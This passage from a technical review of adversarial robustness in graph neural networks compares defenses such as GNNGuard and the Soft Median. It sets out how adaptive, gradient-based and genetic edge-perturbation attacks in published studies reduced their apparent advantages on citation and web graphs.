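Suppose six genuine neighbours have similarities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and two false ones have −0.5. The mean is 0.25 and the median is 0.45. With $\varepsilon=0.8$, measuring from the median removes the false neighbours, which are 0.95 away, but measuring from the mean keeps them, because they are only 0.75 away. The rule still uses each neighbour's similarity to the receiving node, but it now compares that similarity with those of the other neighbours, much as a robust estimator compares messages. It also again requires most neighbours to be genuine, because enough false ones can move the median similarity.

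The filter is less active than this suggests. Cui and colleagues switch it off at nodes with few neighbours. On Cora, they got the best accuracy when they required at least seven neighbours, but the average node in their Cora graph has about four. The filter also allows most similarities at $\varepsilon=0.8$. With a reference value of 0.45, it removes only neighbours whose similarity is below −0.35.

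The filter applies only to the steps that refine the node vectors. The final aggregation uses all edges, with weights computed from the unfiltered similarities. Each neighbour's weights across the three spaces always add up to 1, so a neighbour that the filter removed still has its full total weight in the final aggregation. It is therefore unclear how the filter could provide a strong guarantee.

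Cui and colleagues nevertheless found that it helped. When they removed it, accuracy under a 5% attack fell from 85.5% to 83.5% on Cora and from 53.8% to 40.8% on Cornell. The drop on Cornell is surprising because that graph has only 183 nodes, with about three neighbours each, and the best setting for it required at least six neighbours.

Their main test used Min-Max, a global attack on the edges. The table gives accuracy without an attack and with a 25% budget, in percent:

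| Graph | GCN | RobustGCN | SimPGCN | GJDNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3 / 73.9 | 84.2 / 74.5 | 82.9 / 75.2 | 85.6 / 77.7 |
| PubMed | 85.9 / 62.5 | 86.0 / 62.7 | 87.5 / 77.1 | 88.2 / 68.0 |
| Amazon Photo | 86.7 / 64.5 | 92.9 / 71.4 | 87.2 / 69.3 | 96.4 / 74.9 |
| Texas | 46.4 / 41.6 | 55.2 / 48.0 | 58.3 / 53.8 | 66.7 / 60.5 |

GJDNet was the most accurate under attack on three of these four graphs, but much of its lead existed before the attack. On Cora, it was 2.4 points ahead of the GCN on the clean graph and 3.8 points ahead on the attacked one. The attack lowered its accuracy by 7.9 points, slightly more than SimPGCN's 7.7. On PubMed, it lost 20.2 points and finished well behind SimPGCN. RobustGCN lost about as much as the GCN on every graph except Texas, where it lost more.

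GJDNet also changes the classifier by training each class to occupy a compact sphere. Removing this part of the training loss lowered its score on Cora by 2.6 points, more than removing the filter did, so its overall results are only partly evidence about similarity filtering. The comparison did not include GNNGuard, and none of the three attacks that Cui and colleagues used was designed to evade the filter.

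## Tests with attacks designed for each defense

Most of the evidence so far comes from attacks computed on a plain GCN and then transferred to the defended model. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Geisler and colleagues measured how much more damage an attack does to the Soft Median model when it is computed on that model directly. They chose which edges to change using gradients through the entire model, including graph diffusion.

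### Direct attacks on the Soft Median

They compared direct and transferred versions of two attacks on Cora ML. One was PR-BCD. The other was a greedy variant that flips the edges with the largest gradients and never reverses a choice. With a budget of 10% of the edges, the accuracies in percent were:

| Model | PR-BCD, transferred | PR-BCD, direct | Greedy, transferred | Greedy, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
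| GCN | 64.5 | 63.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| GCN with diffusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 75.2 | 69.0 | 76.5 | 74.9 |

(The GCN's results hardly differ because the transferred attacks also come from a GCN.)

Under the direct PR-BCD attack, the Soft Median's lead over the GCN fell from 10.7 points to 5.5, so about half of its apparent advantage depended on the attacker not knowing about the defense. Testing with only the greedy attack would have missed this, because the Soft Median scored only 1.6 points lower under the direct version than under the transferred one. Against the GCN with diffusion, the direct greedy attack did less damage than the transferred one. Geisler and colleagues infer that gradients on the clean graph predict the effect of a flip very well for a plain GCN, so greedy choices work there. Those gradients predict it less well for the other two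 models, so an attacker who knows the defense still needs a good search method.

The direct PR-BCD attack gave these accuracies at other budgets:

| Budget | GCN | GCN with diffusion | Soft Median with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.2 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| 5% | 70.4 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| 10% | 63.5 | 64.5 | 69.0 |
| 25% | 47.8 | 53.2 | 61.5 |
| 50% | 30.9 | 45.7 | 56.4 |

The Soft Median's lead grows from almost nothing at a 1% budget to 13.7 points at 25%. The largest budgets matter less, because an MLP reaches about 60% accuracy on this graph without edges. The GCN falls below that accuracy soon after a 10% budget, and the Soft Median does so somewhere between 25% and 50%. Diffusion accounts for only 1.0 point of the 5.5-point lead at a 10% budget, so most of the rest comes from the estimator.

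### Seven defenses and a retuned GCN

Mujkanovic and colleagues extended this kind of test to seven defenses. They sorted 49 published defenses into categories and, before running any experiments, picked a representative of each, usually the most cited one. Besides RobustGCN, GNNGuard and the Soft Median with diffusion, they chose Jaccard, SVD, ProGNN and GRAND. Three of the four authors had also worked on the Soft Median. ProGNN learns a cleaned-up version of the graph during training. GRAND randomly blanks out node features during training and averages features over larger neighbourhoods. MedianGCN and the Soft Medoid appeared in the survey but not in the tests.

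The tests covered every defense on Cora ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of the nodes, against both evasion and poisoning. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks had 120 targets per split, 20 from each of six degree groups, the lowest with degree 1 and the highest with degrees from 15 to 25. The local budget went up to 200% of a target's degree, which is enough to break any median. Nearly every target fails at that budget, so the local results mainly measure how large a budget it takes to make a target fail.

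At each budget, they tried several attacks and kept the most damaging result. The most successful local attack was usually brute force, which tries each possible change to one edge at the target or its direct neighbours, keeps the most harmful one, and repeats. It needs only the model's predictions, so it adapts to any defense automatically. For global poisoning, they introduced Meta-PGD, which runs PGD with gradients taken through the whole training procedure. Meta-PGD can revise its earlier edge changes, unlike Metattack, which makes one permanent change at a time.

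Mujkanovic and colleagues also used a stronger baseline than most papers do. They tuned the settings of every model, including the undefended GCN, to make it more robust to their attacks without losing accuracy on the clean graph. The tuned GCN has 64 hidden units instead of 16 and omits the usual dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They found no substantially better settings than the originals for GNNGuard, or for the Soft Median on Cora ML.

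Their score for local attacks is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For global attacks, it is the area between that curve and the accuracy of an MLP:

$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. The result is rescaled so that 0% corresponds to the MLP and 100% to perfect accuracy. A defense that gains robustness by giving up much of its clean accuracy therefore also scores badly.

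### Adapting the attack to each defense

Attacking RobustGCN required almost no adaptation. All its operations have usable gradients, so PGD works on it directly. The only change Mujkanovic and colleagues made was for poisoning, where they raised a small constant under the square root in the sampling step from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ to keep the calculation stable. Researchers who tested RobustGCN only with transferred attacks could have attacked it directly with little extra work.

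GNNGuard was harder to attack because the similarity cut-off in its released code can suppress the gradient for removed edges, leaving the attack with no information about them. Mujkanovic and colleagues moved the filter to another point in the calculation so that these edges still received gradients. This probably helps because the similarities in the second layer depend on vectors that the attack changes, so an edge that fails the cut-off at one step may pass it later. They also raised a constant that keeps the division by the sum of similarities stable. They used these changes only to find the false edges, and made the final measurement on GNNGuard with its filter intact.

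The Soft Median computes distances to the median only for nodes that are already neighbours. An attacker who differentiates through it therefore learns nothing about the effect of adding edges, which is mostly what attackers want to do. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead computed the distance from each neighbourhood's median to every node in the graph. While searching for an attack, they also dropped the step that keeps only the 64 strongest links per node after diffusion.

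The running example makes the effect of these distances concrete. Suppose the attacker links the node to a candidate $u$ with message $x_u$ and a very small edge weight $a_u$. If $t$ is the Soft Median's weighted average before the change, and the genuine messages have equal edge weights of 1, the average moves at the rate

$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial a_u}=\frac{s_u\,(x_u-t)}{\sum_j s_j}$$

where $s_u$ depends on the candidate's distance to the median and the sum runs over the genuine messages. With the five genuine messages from 0.8 to 1.2 and $T=1$, the rate is −0.008 for a candidate at −4 and −0.083 for one at 0. For a plain mean, the rates are −1.0 and −0.2. An attack on a GCN thus prefers the extreme candidate by a factor of five, while a direct attack on the Soft Median prefers the moderate one by a factor of eleven. If the model never computes $s_u$ for nodes outside the neighbourhood,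 the attacker can't make this comparison.

Besides good gradients, the attacks needed a good starting point. Mujkanovic and colleagues started PGD from a set of false edges that had worked against a GCN, and Meta-PGD from a set that had worked against ProGNN. When PGD started without these edges, it did less damage to the Soft Median, presumably because it stopped at a poor local optimum.

A first working attack took about half an hour to develop for Jaccard and three days for SVD, while ProGNN required a collection of tricks.

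### What was left of each defense's advantage

The adapted attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defenses did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about as robust.

A score that is 40% lower does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 points. In the 2021 test with a 10% budget, for example, the Soft Median was 15.2 points above the MLP under the transferred PR-BCD attack and 9.0 points above it under the direct one. That is a drop of 6.2 points in accuracy, but it removes 41% of the margin over the MLP. (The published score covers all budgets rather than just one, so this is only an illustration.)

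SVD failed most severely. It had lost only 5.7 points at a budget of 10% in the 2021 transfer test, but Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced its accuracy on Cora ML to less than 24% with a global budget of 2%. New edges between nodes with many neighbours tend to survive SVD's low-rank approximation, so the adapted attack concentrated on those nodes, whereas Nettack wasted much of its budget on edges that SVD removes.

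Only GRAND and the Soft Median with diffusion kept some advantage over the GCN, and only in some settings. Mujkanovic and colleagues call the second defense "Soft-Medoid-GCN", but this must be a slip, since the model they tested used the Soft Median. Even these two defenses had smaller gains than their original papers reported. The other defenses, including RobustGCN and GNNGuard, therefore showed no meaningful improvement over a tuned GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues plot the individual results as curves, so the differences among these other defenses are harder to state exactly.

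Even the Soft Median's remaining lead may be overstated. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not run the brute-force attack on it, because each trial would have required recomputing the diffusion, but that attack was often the strongest local attack on other models. Researchers have also spent years designing attacks specifically for GCNs. As Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, all these results are upper bounds on robustness, and the bound for the GCN is probably the tightest. A better attack on the Soft Median could narrow the gap further. On the other hand, they lowered the robustness estimate for a defense that most of them had helped to create, which is some evidence that they tried hard to break it.

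The ranking of defenses also varied between graphs. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML, and Cora ML was generally harder to defend against local attacks. Both datasets are small citation graphs, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of data.

### Why deleting edges worked

The successful attacks on GNNGuard and the Soft Median deleted more edges than those on most other models. Most of the changes were still insertions, but deletions were unusually effective, particularly in local attacks.

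This is plausible given how the defenses work. GNNGuard can remove a false neighbour and the Soft Median can reduce its weight, but neither can restore a genuine neighbour that the attacker has removed. If a node's neighbours come from different classes, the attacker can also leave the wrong class in the majority by deleting neighbours from the correct class, as happened with the median in an earlier version of the running example.

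The false edges also changed. Attacks on GNNGuard favoured pairs of nodes with very similar features, presumably to get past its filter. Local attacks on the Soft Median did the same to a lesser degree, but global attacks did not, perhaps because an attacker with many edges can change what counts as an outlier. However, these comparisons pool added and deleted edges. Genuine neighbours tend to be similar and to share a class, so some of the higher similarity may come from the additional deletions.

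Each defense thus had its own weak points, and attacks designed for one did not fully transfer to another. Mujkanovic and colleagues took the strongest global attack on each of eight models, including the GCN, and applied it to all the others. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model damaged that model most. Attacks on ProGNN transferred particularly well. Mujkanovic and colleagues published the attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defenses, but warned that SVD would have partly passed the test without the attack designed for it.

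### GNNGuard's good results in a 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues reached a much more favourable verdict on GNNGuard. They tested nine defenses on up to six graphs, in a project of more than 453,000 training runs, including those used to choose each model's settings. For each of five splits, they chose 50 targets that the model had classified correctly: ten with the most neighbours, ten with the fewest, ten with the largest margin, ten with the smallest, and ten at random. They did not test MedianGCN or the Soft Median.

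They used six existing attacks and a simple baseline of their own. Each existing attack computed its changes on the same type of model whatever the defense was, a GCN in five cases and a simplified GCN in the sixth. The table gives the share of targets that each model misclassified after one change in an evasion attack, averaged over all seven attacks:

| Graph | GCN | RobustGCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
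| Cora | 26.7% | 26.8% | 7.4% |
| Citeseer | 25.4% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| PubMed | 30.6% | 31.4% | 3.8% |

GNNGuard was the best defense on these three graphs, where neighbours mostly share a class. It misclassified 5.0% of targets on average under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning. With five changes, its rate across both settings was 17.6%. RobustGCN was the weakest defense, misclassifying 28.8% of targets with one change and 55.6% with five. On Cora it did no better than an undefended GCN. Ngo and colleagues also found RobustGCN weak, though they mostly used much less informed attacks.

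The most likely reason for the disagreement about GNNGuard is what the attacker knows. An attack on a GCN tends to add neighbours with different features, which GNNGuard is designed to remove, but an attack designed for GNNGuard can avoid adding such neighbours. The difference in budgets also matters, because a single change has little effect on a node with many neighbours, and ten of the 50 targets were the nodes with the most neighbours. But the low error rate at five changes suggests that small budgets do not fully explain the disagreement. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that many defenses withstood Nettack, so their results do not contradict the benchmark where the two studies used similar attacks.

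The baselines differ as well. Ngo and colleagues chose every model's settings by its accuracy on clean data, as someone deploying a model normally would. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose them for robustness, and a GCN tuned this way is harder to beat.

The benchmark's own simple attack is further evidence that the others were a weak test of GNNGuard. It randomly adds or deletes an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the edge to the one with the largest total feature values in its surroundings. On PubMed, this attack made a GCN misclassify only 10.9% of the targets, while the six existing attacks achieved 29.6% to 35.9%. Against GNNGuard, the simple attack did better than the others, at 6.5% compared with 2.5% to 4.3%. The results varied widely between runs, but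 sophisticated attacks should not do worse than a nearly random one if they suit the model. The simple attack may have done better because some of its changes are deletions, which GNNGuard cannot filter out.

Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly on defended models, in 1,500 of their roughly 99,000 attack experiments. They report only marginal differences from the transferred version. This result is weak evidence that GNNGuard would withstand an informed attacker, because running a standard gradient attack on the defended model does not by itself fix the missing gradients. On the Soft Median, the greedy attack also gained only 1.6 points from direct access, while PR-BCD gained 6.2.

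On Chameleon, a graph of linked Wikipedia pages, no attack changed any of GNNGuard's predictions at any budget, because GNNGuard had removed every edge in the graph. Its filter removes edges between dissimilar nodes, and linked pages in Chameleon are often dissimilar. The model then classified each page from its own features, as an MLP does. The error rate of 0% covers only targets that the model had already classified correctly, so it doesn't measure how many pages the model gets right without an attack. On Squirrel, a similar graph, GNNGuard misclassified 31.4% of the targets on average after one change.

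### How 2026 defense papers tested their methods

The 2026 papers on GJDNet, ExpectileGCN and RTA still did not include an attack designed for each model. The comparison of RTA with MedianGCN relied on SGA, an attack that normally computes its changes on a simplified GCN.

SGA is a relatively weak attack, even against a model with no defense. Geisler and colleagues compared it with direct PR-BCD attacks in evasion tests on single nodes, using an ordinary GCN. With a budget of half the target's degree, PR-BCD changed the predicted class of 65% of the targets on Cora ML, and SGA changed 51%. On the larger arXiv graph, with a budget of a quarter of the degree, the rates were 92% and 58%. A model may therefore withstand SGA only because the attack is too weak.

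A simple filter can be easy to test directly, even on a large graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a network that removes edges between nodes with low cosine similarity, much like the released GNNGuard but without its reweighting. On arXiv, this network was more robust than a GCN to a transferred attack, but it did slightly worse than the GCN when they ran PR-BCD on the network itself. The direct attack took only 250 steps, though they ran it only once.

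### Attacks that need no gradients

Much of the work in designing these attacks went into repairing gradients. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this work by using a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's predictions. The algorithm starts with random lists of edges to flip, applies each list to the graph and measures the model's accuracy. It keeps the lists that lower accuracy most, creates new ones by joining parts of two good lists, and replaces some of the edges at random. It repeats these steps many times.

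To make the search more efficient, each new edge must have at least one end at a node that is under attack and not yet misclassified, since further changes at a misclassified node would gain nothing. For large graphs, the algorithm can also attack the nodes in groups, one after another. Averaged over all the experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack, but this figure is not specific to robust aggregation.

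Akhondzadeh and colleagues give another reason, besides missing values, why gradients can mislead an attacker. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to one edge, but an attack flips whole edges, several at a time. They found many pairs of edges where flipping either edge alone lowered the model's loss but flipping both raised it. An attack that considers edges one by one would reject these useful pairs. PR-BCD hardly improved with more steps or larger blocks, while EvA kept improving with larger populations and longer runs.

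They also object to the usual evasion test, in which the model trains on the same graph that the attacker later changes. A model could be perfectly robust in that test by memorising the clean graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore train on part of the graph and add the test nodes afterwards. RobustGCN, GNNGuard and the Soft Median don't store the original edges to compare with later ones, so the usual test does not obviously favour them over a GCN.

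This kind of search would be well suited to attacking MedianGCN, because the attacker would not need a smooth substitute for the median. GNNGuard's cut-off would not be an obstacle either. The Soft Median with diffusion would take more computation to attack, because every candidate changes the graph and so requires a new diffusion. The brute-force attack was ruled out for the same reason.
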